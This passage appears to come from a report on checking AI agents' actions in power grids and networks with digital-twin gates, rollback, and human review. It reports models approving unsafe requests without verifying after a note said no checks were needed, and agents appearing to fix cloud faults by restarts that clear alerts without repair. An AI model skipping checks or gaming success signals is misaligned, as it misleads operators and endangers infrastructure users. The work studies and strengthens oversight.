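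The proof applies only if the model is correct, the monitor measures the whole state, the disturbance is small enough to leave the system in the region the proof covers, and no other controller interferes. If an engineer proves that the first queue controller is stable and another team later adds a second one, the proof no longer applies. The gate could detect this by calculating the original $V$ from live measurements, since $V$ would rise from 0.60 to 0.84 in one step. For a large grid with many types of converter, finding a suitable function at all may be the hardest part.

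### Limiting each step and falling back

A stable system can still break a limit on its way to the target. At $k = 0.9$, the queue's error eventually dies out, but first it swings to 0.89 on the opposite side. A control barrier function deals with this problem. It is a number $h$ that is positive inside the limits and zero at the edge, and the gate allows only actions that satisfy

$$h(t+1) \geq (1-\gamma)\,h(t)$$

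where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. An action may therefore use up at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the remaining room.

Suppose a city's voltage is 103 percent, the limit is 105 and $\gamma$ is 0.25. The room is 2 points, so the next action may raise the voltage by at most 0.5. If an AI system's action would raise it by 1.5, the gate can reduce the rise to 0.5 instead of rejecting the action. The following step may then add at most 0.375, so the voltage approaches the limit but never passes it. A small $\gamma$ also allows for prediction error. Even if each rise were three times as large as predicted, a step would use only three quarters of the remaining room.

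That guarantee covers the effects of the gate's own actions. If the voltage is 104.7 percent and the clouds part, solar power might raise it by half a point without any controller command. The gate has to leave enough margin for the largest such disturbance, and some available command has to be able to bring the voltage down again. The guarantee also covers only what $h$ measures, so a barrier based on line loading doesn't protect against poorly damped swings.

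Another approach, the simplex architecture, lets a complex controller run while a monitor watches. If the system gets too close to danger, the monitor switches to a simpler, thoroughly tested controller, early enough for that controller to recover. Suppose the AI system can raise the voltage by 0.5 percentage points a minute, the monitor takes a reading every minute, and the backup needs two minutes to take effect. The voltage could rise by 1.5 points after the last acceptable reading, so with a limit of 105 percent, the monitor has to switch at 103.5 percent.

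*Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (Ghassemi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile network system in which a language model makes the slow decisions and local controllers make the fast ones, much as in the Ericsson system described earlier. If the language model stops working, the local controllers keep running. A simplified twin checks each command from the language model, and each check took 85 milliseconds on one workstation. If the check cannot finish in time, the system rejects the command and uses a safe fallback.

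*Agentic AI-RAN* (2026), by contrast, runs a network twin alongside the controller but lets control continue without it if the twin fails or drifts too far from the real network. This keeps the service running, but it removes the check just when the network may be behaving unusually. Continuing without the twin seems reasonable only for actions that an operator would also have approved without one.

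### When the twin does not match the grid

Rafy tested his gate, TwinGridShield, on 1,000 proposals, varying the grid's load slightly each time. A simple random program stood in for the AI agent. In 500 of the trials, it was set to propose an unsafe action 84 percent of the time, and it did so 421 times. A gate that checked only the form of the commands released all 421 unsafe proposals. A filter that searched the instructions for suspicious wording released 210. TwinGridShield released none and did not block any safe action.

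This result shows that the software applies its own rule correctly. It provides almost no other evidence about safety, because the evaluator used the same model, measurements and line ratings as the gate to decide which actions were unsafe.

Rafy then changed the true grid while leaving the gate's twin as it was.

| Size of the error | Unsafe actions accepted, loads wrong | Unsafe actions accepted, true line ratings lower than modeled |
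|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Wrong ratings did more damage than load errors because the ratings were all wrong in the same direction. The load errors were random, so an overestimate at one bus could offset an underestimate at another. In 2006, E.ON's dispatchers made the more damaging kind of mistake when they relied on a higher current setting than the one RWE's equipment used.

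A safety margin can protect against line ratings that are too high, but it also blocks some safe actions. If true ratings might be 20 percent lower than modeled, the gate can treat a 100 MW line as an 80 MW line. But if the 100 MW rating is correct, the gate will block every action that would put between 80 and 100 MW on the line.

The test covered one action at a time, in steady state, on a small grid with ratings that Rafy assigned for the test. It included no voltage limits, dynamics, cascades or sequences of actions. A gate that scored perfectly could still approve an action that left the grid unstable.

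### Evidence that the proposer did not use

Operators cannot lower every limit enough to cover every possible error in their records. Xia tested whether a few extra measurements would work better. The study used 1,654 requests to let solar plants produce more power on a simulated local grid, all chosen to bring the highest voltage close to the limit of 105 percent. Safe requests would leave it 0.05 to 1 percentage point below the limit, and unsafe ones would take it 0.05 to 1.5 points above.

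A gate that used a full twin and conventional data checks approved 3 percent of the unsafe requests when its records were correct, and 42 percent when a record listed the wrong phase for a solar plant. Local grids carry power on three wires, called phases, and many small solar plants connect to only one of them. If the records list the wrong one, the twin adds the plant's power to the wrong wire and predicts the voltage rise in the wrong place.

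Xia's improved gate reads four customer meters near the solar plants and adds the predicted rise to each reading. Suppose the twin estimates the present voltage at 103 percent and predicts a rise of 1.5 points. That total, 104.5 percent, would pass. But if a meter reads 104 percent, the total is 105.5 percent and the gate rejects the request. This works better than checking whether the twin and the meter roughly agree, because a one-point disagreement may look minor but still put the total over the limit. The gate then tries a quarter or half of the change to test the predicted rise.

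| Gate | Unsafe requests approved with wrong phase labels | Safe requests rejected with correct records |
|---|---|---|
| Twin with data checks | 42% | 3% |
| Same, with meters | 28% | 21% |
| Same, with a trial action | 21% | 3% |
| Same, with both | 12% | 22% |
| Twin with the limit lowered by 0.5% | 13% | 51% |
| Twin with the limit lowered by 1% | 0% | 100% |

The meters and the trial action together performed about as well as the half-percent margin, but rejected fewer than half as many safe requests. The meter check rejected 56 percent of safe requests that came within 0.25 percent of the limit, but only 1 percent of those that stayed between 0.75 and 1 percent below it. It would probably reject few ordinary safe requests, because they do not come so close to the limit. The independent meters also stopped most unsafe requests when someone had falsified other data.

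Adding meters can make the gate reject more safe requests, because each additional meter can read slightly too high. With correct records, the full gate rejected 11 percent of safe requests when it read one meter and 37 percent when it read sixteen. More accurate meters would reduce these rejections.

The remaining 12 percent shows how hard it is to find fully independent evidence. The meters measure voltage correctly, but the list of which meter is on which phase comes from the same records as the twin. The trial action can expose a wrong label, since the voltage rises by a different amount than predicted, but in a quarter-size trial the difference is often hard to distinguish from measurement noise. A larger trial would show the difference more clearly but would be more likely to break the limit itself.

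Other record errors followed the same pattern. When a line's true impedance was higher than recorded, the improved gate cut unsafe approvals from 24 to 10 percent. When a solar plant's voltage control was off but recorded as on, it cut them from 12 to 3 percent. Conventional data checks already caught the largest errors. When a switch was recorded in the wrong position, the twin gate approved no unsafe requests, but it also rejected all the safe ones and would have kept doing so until someone corrected the record.

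The study used steady-state snapshots of one local grid, so it shows how independent evidence can protect a voltage limit. The same method may not work for a stability margin, which no single meter can measure.

### Agents that may use the gate and agents that must

Xia also had three language models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, decide such requests, with tools to run the twin, read meters and try part of a change. At first no gate restricted their decisions, but they still read independent meters in at least 89 percent of cases and often approved only part of a request.

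They were less reliable when the records or instructions were misleading. With wrong phase labels, Haiku's decisions broke the voltage limit for 4 of 23 unsafe requests, Sonnet's for 1 and Opus's for none. Adding checking rules to the prompt changed these counts to 1, 4 and 2, too small a difference to show that the rules helped or harmed. A note that no verification was necessary led Haiku to approve two unsafe requests without reading a meter.

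The models without a gate were also cautious in safe cases with correct records, where they released only 68 to 76 percent of the requested power. A simple program that trusted the twin but had to pass the improved gate released 96 percent. A good gate may therefore let an operator use a less cautious proposer and more of the equipment's capacity.

In another experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the improved gate as a tool. In one version, the models could ignore it. In the other, the simulated grid applied only settings the gate had approved.

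| Proposer | Used the gate when free to choose | Violations in 164 unsafe cases, free to choose | Violations, gate required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 93% | 10 | 12 |
| Sonnet | 100% | 11 | 14 |
| Program that never calls the gate | 0% | 72 | 0 |

The requirement made no clear difference for the two language models. The gate itself had approved nearly all the actions that led to violations, mostly with wrong phase labels and after a quarter-size trial. Of 135 settings it approved after a quarter-size trial, 44 were unsafe, compared with 1 of 119 after a half-size trial. The gate uses the smaller trial when there is less room below the limit, so those cases were also harder. With the requirement, Haiku released 5 percentage points less of the power it could safely have released, and Sonnet released 2 points less.

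The requirement prevented all 72 violations by the program that never called the gate, because it blocked everything that program proposed. An operator cannot know whether the next agent will be as careful as Sonnet, so requiring the gate is worth losing a few points of output. But if the proposer already checks its work, only a better gate will reduce the remaining violations.

### Checking a network change in advance

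Changes to data networks are easier to test than changes to power grids, because network configurations are text that a program can analyze completely. In pre-change verification, a tool calculates which sites can reach each other before and after a proposed change, and compares the results. Suppose 1,000 pairs of sites can communicate and an engineer wants to block one pair. If the tool finds that the change would leave only 998 pairs able to communicate, the engineer knows that the change would also block a second pair by mistake.

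In *Aether*, Auge, Betts and colleagues (2026) describe a system from Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom that works this way. Language-model agents read the purpose of a change, write a test plan and choose the tools. Conventional programs do the calculations, and a person gives the final approval. Choosing a test network involves the same compromise between accuracy and cost as it does on a power grid.

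| Test network | Closeness to the real one | How large a network it can cover | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the configurations | Low to medium | Large | Contains no traffic |
| Simulation of traffic | Medium | Medium | Needs the network's layout from another tool |
| Emulation with real router software | High | Small | Needs a lot of computing power |
| Physical copy | Highest | Smallest | Can test only a few cases |

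A configuration model would detect the pair of sites that the engineer cut off by mistake, but not a change that sent too much traffic over one link. In tests on eight invented changes and several past incidents, Aether found all the errors and took 6 to 7 minutes per change. Eight scenarios are too few to estimate how often it would miss an error.

Aether also handles overlapping approvals. It tests each change against a numbered snapshot of the network. If another team's change to the same part of the configuration goes live first, the later change must pass its tests again on the new snapshot. A similar rule would have caught the conflict between the two maintenance requests in the earlier power example, where each reviewer assumed all five lines were in service.

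Mobile networks often leave less time for such tests. The system in *From RAN Control to Agentic Intelligence* (2026) first uses a fast digital twin to discard poor options, then tests the few that remain on one that runs the full network software. The system is intended for slow decisions, such as how to save energy, but programs that adjust radio equipment may have to decide in less than a second.

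Zhang, Hossen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTwin*, found that simulating eight seconds of a network with four cells took about two minutes. Their gate therefore uses the simulator only to keep the twin up to date. For each proposed action, a much simpler model predicts the result in microseconds, and the gate uses recent errors to set a range around the prediction. It approves the action only if the whole range is within the limits. Suppose the model predicts that a cell will run at 44 percent of its capacity and the limit is 50 percent. If the range extends 10 percent of the predicted value either way, its upper end is 48.4 percent and the gate approves the action, but if it extends 15 percent, the upper end is 50.6 percent and the gate refuses.

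The width $q$ of the range adjusts itself:

$$q(t+1) = \max\{0,\; q(t) + \gamma\,(\text{err}(t) - \alpha)\}$$

Here $\text{err}(t)$ is 1 if the last result fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the error rate the operator will tolerate, and $\gamma$ sets how fast the width changes. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a miss widens the range nine times as much as a correct prediction narrows it, so in the long run about one result in ten falls outside. This works even if the model is inaccurate, but a poor model makes the range wider, so the gate refuses more actions.

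With the tolerance set to 5 percent, the gate wrongly approved an unsafe action in 0.16 percent of decisions in the worst test with changing conditions. With the tolerance loosened to 30 percent, it still refused more than half of the safe actions and captured only 40 percent of the possible energy savings. The guarantee limits unsafe approvals as a share of all decisions, including refusals, so a gate that refuses nearly everything meets it easily. At the 30 percent tolerance, about one in 13 of the actions the gate approved were unsafe.

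The same project found that replies to commands can be misleading, a problem that no prediction can solve. In one open-source 5G system, base stations reported that they had carried out a command when nothing had changed. Two versions of a control protocol also assigned different meanings to the same reply, so a program could receive a failure report for a command that had worked and might send it again. Zhang and colleagues therefore confirm each action by measuring the equipment's behavior instead of relying on its reply.

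### Staged rollout and automatic rollback

Twins miss some faults, so network operators often introduce a change in stages, applying it to a few devices and checking the results before continuing. If a change breaks every router it touches, an operator who starts with 10 of 1,000 routers loses only those 10. A small first stage is less likely to catch rarer faults. If the change breaks one router in 200, there is a 95 percent chance that the first 10 will all work.

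Staging can also miss a loss of stability that appears only after most of the system has changed. Suppose 100 servers share work that takes up 90 percent of their total capacity, and an update makes each server 15 percent slower. After the first server is updated, the load is 90.1 percent of capacity. The service looks healthy until about two thirds of the servers have the update, when the load exceeds capacity. An engineer could have predicted this from the first updated server's speed, but not from alarms about the service as a whole.

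Automatic rollback restores the old settings when a measurement gets worse. It can miss harmful changes or reverse healthy ones. In an example from Bilal and colleagues, the system reverses 18 of 20 harmful changes and 2 of 20 healthy ones. It reverses half of all changes, but that overall rate does not measure how well it distinguishes harmful changes from healthy ones.

Rakuten Mobile, a Japanese operator, uses automatic rollback on its live network. Software forecasts demand from data it collects every 15 minutes, then switches off some antennas on 4G cells or locks 5G cells to save energy. If service indicators get worse, it reverses the change and waits before trying again. Repeated failures create a ticket for staff. In *6G*, Soldani, Nahi and colleagues (2026), who work for the company, cite a TM Forum assessment as evidence that this loop is in use. The assessment checked the method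 and the supporting records but did not measure the network's performance.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, turn rollback into a formal rule for AI agents that repair cloud services. The agent records the state of the service, runs up to 20 commands, and then compares the severity of the problem before and after. Severity is a weighted count:

$$\mu = w_1 A + w_2 B + w_3 L$$

where $A$ is the number of alerts, $B$ the number of broken service commitments and $L$ the number of unhealthy machines. If $\mu$ is no higher than before, the agent keeps the changes. Otherwise a separate program undoes them, the latest one first. For example, if severity goes from 15 to 22 and then to 11, the changes stay. If it goes from 15 to 24 and then to 30, the program restores the state at 15.

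This rule permits partial repairs that a strict limit check would block. If an action reduced a line's loading from 130 to 110 percent, Rafy's gate would reject it because the line would still be over its limit. The no-regression rule would accept the action and let the agent continue from there.

The ability to undo failed attempts made a large difference in tests with GPT-4o, an older language model. STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems when it could undo failed attempts and try again, 3 when it could retry but not undo, and 2 when it had only one attempt. Failed repairs seem to have left the service harder to fix. STRATUS also solved 9 of a second set of 18 problems, but that score is less convincing. *SREGym* (2026) notes that 8 of those 18 problems can appear solved after a program only restarts parts of the service, which clears the alert without fixing the defect. Chen and colleagues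 acknowledge that STRATUS benefited from this in eight problems.

The rule guarantees that the severity score is no worse after each set of commands than it was at the start. This guarantee assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that the undo restores the earlier state exactly, and that each set of commands is short. Customers may still notice the temporary rise from 15 to 22.

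The score can also miss a loss of stability. In the earlier example of a service whose load rises from 450 to 750 requests per second, the change would trigger no alert and break no service commitment, so the no-regression rule would keep it. The score would need another term for the service's ability to recover by itself.

### When undoing the command does not undo the harm

Rollback may restore a system's old settings without returning the system to its old state. For example, if a faulty update briefly cuts the capacity of a service running at a vulnerable load, retries can keep the service overloaded even after rollback restores the capacity. The configuration then matches the checkpoint, but operators still have to turn traffic away.

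Power grids behave similarly. If opening a line causes a power plant to disconnect, closing the line again will not restart the plant. There may also not be enough time to close it. In the Iberian blackout, 27 seconds passed between the transformer failure near Granada and complete collapse. A monitor that collects data every 15 minutes would have been too slow to prevent the collapse. Protection against disturbances this fast has to come from the checks before the action and from automatic controls that engineers have already approved.

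Undoing an action can also cause harm if another program has made changes in the meantime. Suppose an agent raises the number of servers from 10 to 12, and five minutes later another program raises it to 15 because demand has grown. If the first agent then undoes its change by restoring the number to 10, it removes five servers that the service now needs. STRATUS prevents such conflicts among its own agents by letting only one make changes at a time, but its lock does not stop people or other companies' software from making changes. Chen and colleagues also note that a simple undo may not restore data inside applications or reverse effects outside the system. For example, a program can reverse a change to a billing system, but not the payments that customers made while the wrong prices were showing.

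## When does human approval add protection?

Gates miss some unsafe actions, and rollback cannot always undo the damage, so many operators want a person to approve an action before it goes ahead. This adds protection only if the person sometimes makes a better decision than the gate. Suppose a gate approves 3 of every 100 unsafe proposals. A reviewer with independent measurements might stop two of those three, but one who sees only the gate's "passed" message will probably approve them all, so the extra step adds only delay.

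### What a reviewer needs

To change the outcome, a reviewer needs enough time, evidence beyond the AI system's own summary, the skill to judge that evidence, the authority to refuse, and a workable alternative.

The human approver is usually the slowest part of the process. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that suggests switching actions in under three seconds and leaves the final decision to the operator. Making this assistant faster would barely shorten the process.

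Air traffic controllers in Britain are trained never to rely solely on tools when making a decision, according to *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026). When in doubt, they check a tool's output against other tools, and they learn from colleagues which unusual cases a tool handles badly.

Learning to spot an AI system's plausible errors takes years. Bilal and colleagues expect junior operators to benefit from the system's guidance but to be worse than experienced operators at catching those errors.

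Reviewers' authority to refuse an action can be weaker in practice than on paper. If they have to justify refusals but not approvals, approving is easier. Refusal also achieves little without an alternative, such as the spare reactor in the earlier example of a city with high voltage.

These conditions get easier to meet as the time available grows.

| Condition | Seconds | Minutes | A day ahead |
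|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Too little to read a request | Enough to compare finished results | Enough to run new studies |
| Evidence | Whatever is already on the screen | Separate meters, a second tool, a call to a neighboring operator | An independent study |
| Skill | Practiced responses | Knowledge of the local grid | Help from specialists |
| Authority | A stop button | Refusal, if the grid can safely wait | Refusal, or a request for changes |
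| Alternative | An automatic fallback | Measures prepared in advance | Redispatch or postponed maintenance |

### When requests outnumber reviewers

Suppose AI agents send 200 requests during a 12-hour shift and each takes six minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 20 hours. One person could review at most 120 during the shift, even without breaks or other duties.

After about 23 minutes, a new request has to wait a quarter of an hour for review, and by the end of the shift it would wait eight hours. The reviewer could keep up by spending 3.6 minutes on each request, but would probably have to drop the slowest checks, such as comparing independent measurements. One possible failure of systems with several AI agents is that oversight becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*).

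An operator could hire more reviewers. The waits below for two and three reviewers come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times vary widely around six minutes.

| Reviewers | Share of the shift each spends reviewing | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, with 80 requests left over | Grows to 8 hours |
| 2 | 83% | 14 minutes |
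| 3 | 56% | 1.3 minutes |

Two reviewers have enough hours to handle all the requests, but some requests still wait because several sometimes arrive close together. During a disturbance many would arrive at once, so the waits would be longest when delay is most dangerous. Reviewers also have to know what their colleagues have approved, or they may repeat the earlier mistake of approving two maintenance requests that are each safe alone but unsafe together.

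The operator can also allow fewer actions or limit their rate. The British test described earlier accepted only switching changes that relieved at least 10 MW. If a similar minimum removed half of the 200 requests, the rest would take ten hours to review. A limit of five requests an hour would cut review time to six hours. Either way, the operator gives up some of the benefit of automation.

An operating envelope approved in advance keeps more of that benefit. If it covers 170 of the 200 requests, a reviewer can spend 12 minutes on each of the other 30 and still finish in six hours. Engineers can study the envelope for weeks because they aren't responding to an overloaded line. They have to define it carefully, because nobody will review those 170 actions before they happen.

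Air traffic control has a similar capacity problem. The number of aircraft an airspace can handle depends mainly on how many its controllers can monitor, according to Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. One response is to plan traffic flows up to seven days ahead, which gives people ample time to review automated recommendations.

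Another is to share the work with software. In simulations by DLR, the German aerospace center, human air traffic controllers paired with a digital controller handled up to 25 percent more traffic than a sector's current maximum, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*. If the software failed at that peak, the human controller would be left with more traffic than the sector's limit allows.

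### What studies of operators have measured

The study closest to real grid operation comes from AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested TenneT's switching tool with all eight senior operators who use it. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four operators needed no help, two asked a question near the end, and two needed help more often. Average scores were 90 out of 100 for task success and 69 for trust. Three operators then did some freer tasks and reported almost no workload.

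The study shows that operators can use the tool, but not whether they would catch a poor recommendation, because none of the tasks included one. In the recordings, operators sometimes skipped the last step of opening the substation drawing, which shows the exact switching actions, because they already knew them. Skipping this step saves time when the recommendation is familiar, but the drawing is where a reviewer would notice an unexpected switch.

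A study at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory found too little reliance on machine advice. In *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (2022), Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues had one expert with control-room experience solve problems on a simulated grid, with and without advice from a neural network, in trials of about ten minutes each. The expert was slightly faster without the advice, though the difference was not statistically significant.

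The expert often ignored the advice, which differed from normal operating practice. The tool also identified equipment by bus number, while operators know substations by name. One participant is too few to show how operators in general would behave. But distrust is also a problem, because a reviewer who distrusts good advice rejects safe actions.

Trust in automation may also affect situation awareness, a person's understanding of what is happening and what will probably happen next. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes a study that followed 12 student air traffic controllers through a 16-week internship. Students who trusted the automation more tended to have poorer situation awareness, possibly because they had become complacent. But the group was small, and students who understood less of the traffic may instead have relied more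 on the automation as a result.

Experience with false alarms keeps people aware of a tool's limits, but it could also teach them to dismiss a real warning. In *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a British controller recalls that at least half of the potential conflicts one tool flagged were not conflicts, so controllers had to get good at weeding them out.

Explanations can help people find errors. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched two AI agents manage a simulated sector while a display showed which aircraft each agent treated as relevant. They noticed that one agent gave too much weight to the risk of a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, when the difference in speed was only 12 knots. An instruction alone would not have revealed that reasoning. These were early sessions to improve the design, so they provide examples but no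 error rates.

CODA, an air traffic project, uses software that predicts a controller's mental state and adjusts how much the automation does accordingly. The project reports improvements in workload, stress and fatigue in a simulation with human controllers, but its summary gives no figures and the system is at an early stage.

The AI4REALNET project runs until March 2027 and should produce more evidence. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* lists 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios, and methods for measuring operators' trust and workload. It covers the period to September 2025 and includes no results from operators.

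### Evidence from other fields

Experiments in chemical process control have been larger, though mostly with people who are not professional operators. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, divided 92 volunteers into four groups that each handled three emergencies in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The participants had an average age of 25 and a background in chemical engineering (*Managing the unexpected*, 2025). The group with paper procedures and alarms ranked by priority rated its procedures slightly higher than the other groups rated theirs, including the group with AI support.

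*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 participants with and without AI advice in a simulation of the same kind of plant. Those with the advice reported less workload and had better situation awareness. However, low workload is ambiguous, because a person who has stopped checking the advice would also report it.

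Abbas and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 32 graduate students diagnosed problems at a nuclear plant. A support system reduced both their errors and their decision time by 25 percent. Good advice can help, but a reviewer also has to perform well when the advice is bad.

### Nobody has studied the thousandth approval

Unsafe requests should be rare, which makes them hard to study. If 1 request in 1,000 is unsafe and a reviewer sees 60 per shift, the reviewer will see an unsafe one about once every 17 shifts. A short experiment cannot show how carefully a reviewer reads requests after weeks of seeing only safe ones.

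Bilal and colleagues surveyed work on AI in network operations published up to August 28, 2026. They found no study whose main contribution was a long-term evaluation of how people work with an operational language-model agent. In the studies they did find, engineers judged, for example, whether an AI system's diagnosis seemed correct or readable. None of these studies measured how fatigue, over-reliance or loss of skill develops over sustained use.

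One recommendation is for operators to practice working without the agent, through regular manual exercises and replays of past incidents. This is sensible, though there is little direct evidence on how often they would need to do this.

### How much authority people should keep

Sharma and Pursiainen would require a person's approval for high-consequence actions, such as restoring service or reconfiguring a network. People can interpret an unfamiliar situation and make moral and practical judgments that no one programmed in advance. They may also know things the software does not. For example, an operator might refuse a switching action after a hospital reports trouble with its backup generator.

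The strongest argument against requiring human approval is that the approval may not be careful. This does not justify removing people from decisions that cannot be undone, but it is a good reason to ask them for fewer approvals and prepare them better. Sharma and Pursiainen themselves note that stress, information overload and bias make human decisions worse in a crisis. Bilal and colleagues add fatigue, time pressure and unclear responsibility. In 2006, E.ON's dispatchers had full authority and still made the grid less secure.

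A second position is that people should set the limits and handle only the exceptions. Swissgrid's autopilot works roughly this way. The capacity example and Xia's experiment both support this position. In the experiment, a simple program with a compulsory gate released more of the safe solar power than cautious language models did.

Sending only the exceptions to a person gives the hardest cases to someone with little recent practice. Driving differs from control-room work, but a fatal crash offers a warning. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), US investigators found that complacency about automation was a major factor when a test self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and they recommended that manufacturers monitor drivers' attention.

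Earlier warnings would give operators time to understand a situation before taking over. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a grid assistant that alerts the operator in advance when its confidence in an action is low. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, presents software from AI4REALNET that predicts when an AI agent will fail. Such tools can still miss some failures.

The third position is that some fast actions are safer without a person, because waiting has its own risk. Let $p$ be the chance that an action is unsafe after passing the gate, $d$ the share of unsafe actions that the reviewer stops, $h$ the risk of an outage per minute of waiting, and $t$ the review time in minutes. If an unsafe action and an outage during the wait would do equal harm, review reduces the total risk only when

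$$p\,d > h\,t$$

Suppose 0.5 percent of the actions that pass are unsafe and the reviewer stops half of them. Review then prevents harm in 0.25 percent of cases. If an overloaded line has a 0.1 percent chance of disconnecting each minute, a six-minute review adds a 0.6 percent risk of disconnection. Review is worthwhile here only if it takes less than two and a half minutes. For an action planned a day ahead, $h$ is close to zero, so almost any competent review helps.

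Automatic actions can also do harm faster than anyone can stop them. Load shedding probably made the Iberian blackout worse, and AWS's load balancers removed healthy servers. A person could not have approved each of those steps in time. For actions this fast, people add protection by testing the settings beforehand and by being able to switch the automation off, as AWS's engineers eventually did.

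The three positions conflict mainly over actions that can wait a few minutes. Human approval seems worthwhile for these when requests are few, a mistake would be hard to undo and delay is safe. Small, frequent and reversible actions are better suited to an envelope of preset limits. European law will require that people can oversee and stop high-risk systems, but it lets the operator choose between approval and an envelope.

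### What the approval screen should show

A reviewer with only a few minutes relies heavily on what the screen shows. Many screens show only the current problem and the proposed solution, which is not enough to judge stability. The reviewer also needs to see the worst failure that could happen next, the remaining margin, the uncertainty in both, and how to reverse the action.

Suppose the same city with three 100 MW lines draws 90 MW at 2 a.m. The voltage is 107 percent, and an AI system proposes opening line C until 5:30 a.m. The substation's spare reactor is available.

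| | Proposal: open line C | Alternative: connect the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage after the action | 104% | 104% |
| Worst next failure | Line A or B fails, and the last line carries 90% of its limit | One line fails, and the other two carry 45% each |
| Margin to voltage collapse after that failure | 60 MW | More than 160 MW |
| If demand reaches 98 MW, the top of the forecast range | 98% loading, 52 MW margin | 49% loading, more than 150 MW margin |
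| Way back | Reclose line C, though its breaker might fail to close | Disconnect the reactor, which takes effect almost at once |
| If nobody approves | Voltage stays at 107% | Voltage stays at 107% |

The proposal passes the line-limit checks, so approval would look reasonable to a reviewer who saw only the left column. With both columns on the screen, the reviewer can see immediately that the reactor is the better choice.

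According to *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024), a core cause of inappropriate reliance is AI systems that offer a finished recommendation and ignore the rest of the decision process. TenneT's tool instead gives operators evidence for and against several options. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect this approach to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance.

The table's content also fits how operators think. Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, reports on simulator training with operators from four utilities. The operators described the grid's present state, but they also talked about operating limits, plans of action and factors that might disrupt those plans. They struggled to manage alarms, and Fallon recommends uniform terminology and help files linked to each alarm. The screen should therefore call a substation by the name operators use.

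The approval screen should show only some of the information at first. Bessa points out that control rooms already spread information over many screens and applications. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a display that lets controllers replay an AI agent's decisions step by step. That much detail helps with training and with reviewing events afterwards, but it would burden controllers during routine work. On a grid, the table could appear first, with the full calculations one click away. Because operators sometimes skip the switching details, the first view should also highlight any step that differs from the usual procedure.

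The reviewer should be able to tell where each number comes from. If the AI system and the gate used the same network twin, their agreement adds little, so the screen should also show at least one measurement that neither used. If nobody has calculated the damping, the screen should show "not calculated" instead of omitting the line, since a reviewer may take a missing warning as a sign that the grid is stable.

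Finally, the screen should give reviewers other options besides approving a request. Bilal and colleagues recommend recording acceptances, changes, rejections, overrides and emergency bypasses separately. If the record shows that a reviewer accepted 500 requests in a row at ten seconds each, the approvals have probably become a formality.

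## How can a review process itself be tested?

A tester can use a log of decisions to spot a reviewer who approves requests too quickly to have read them, but not to tell whether the decisions were right. For that, the tester needs to know which requests were unsafe, either from a more accurate simulation than the reviewer had or from what happened afterwards. The same tests apply whether the reviewer is a person, a gate, or both together.

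### Five measures

The unsafe-approval rate is the share of unsafe actions that a reviewer approves, and the false-rejection rate is the share of safe actions that it rejects. A useless reviewer can score zero on the first by rejecting everything, or on the second by approving everything.

Both rates treat all mistakes alike. Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, weight each missed danger by its severity. If $D$ is the set of dangerous cases, $M$ the ones that were missed and $s(C)$ the severity of case $C$, the severity-weighted error is

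$$\frac{\sum_{C \in M} s(C)}{\sum_{C \in D} s(C)}$$

Suppose a test contains 100 unsafe requests. Ninety-nine would each deprive customers of 10 megawatt-hours of electricity, and one would cause a blackout that deprives them of 10,000. A reviewer that approves three of the small ones has an unsafe-approval rate of 3 percent and a severity-weighted error of 0.3 percent. A reviewer that approves only the blackout request has a lower unsafe-approval rate of 1 percent but a severity-weighted error of 91 percent.

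A test should measure decision delay, the time from request to decision, for the slowest decisions as well as the typical ones. In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, 99 percent of a grid controller's decisions took less than 0.77 seconds, but the slowest took 10.2 seconds. That delay does no harm there because the controller acts every five minutes, but it could be too long for a gate that handles faster actions. If a request expires before the reviewer decides, the test should count it as rejected.

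The last measure is the benefit lost when reviewers reject safe actions. Two reviewers with the same false-rejection rate can differ greatly on this measure, because one may block mostly trivial savings while the other blocks actions that would have relieved overloaded lines.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose a reviewer handles 10,000 requests, of which 1 percent are unsafe. It approves 3 percent of the unsafe requests and rejects 5 percent of the safe ones.

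| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 3 | 97 | 100 |
| Truly safe | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| Total | 9,408 | 592 | 10,000 |

The reviewer judges 9,502 requests correctly, an accuracy of 95 percent. Approving everything would be 99 percent accurate, because only 100 of the 10,000 requests are unsafe, but it would let through 33 times as many unsafe actions as the reviewer does.

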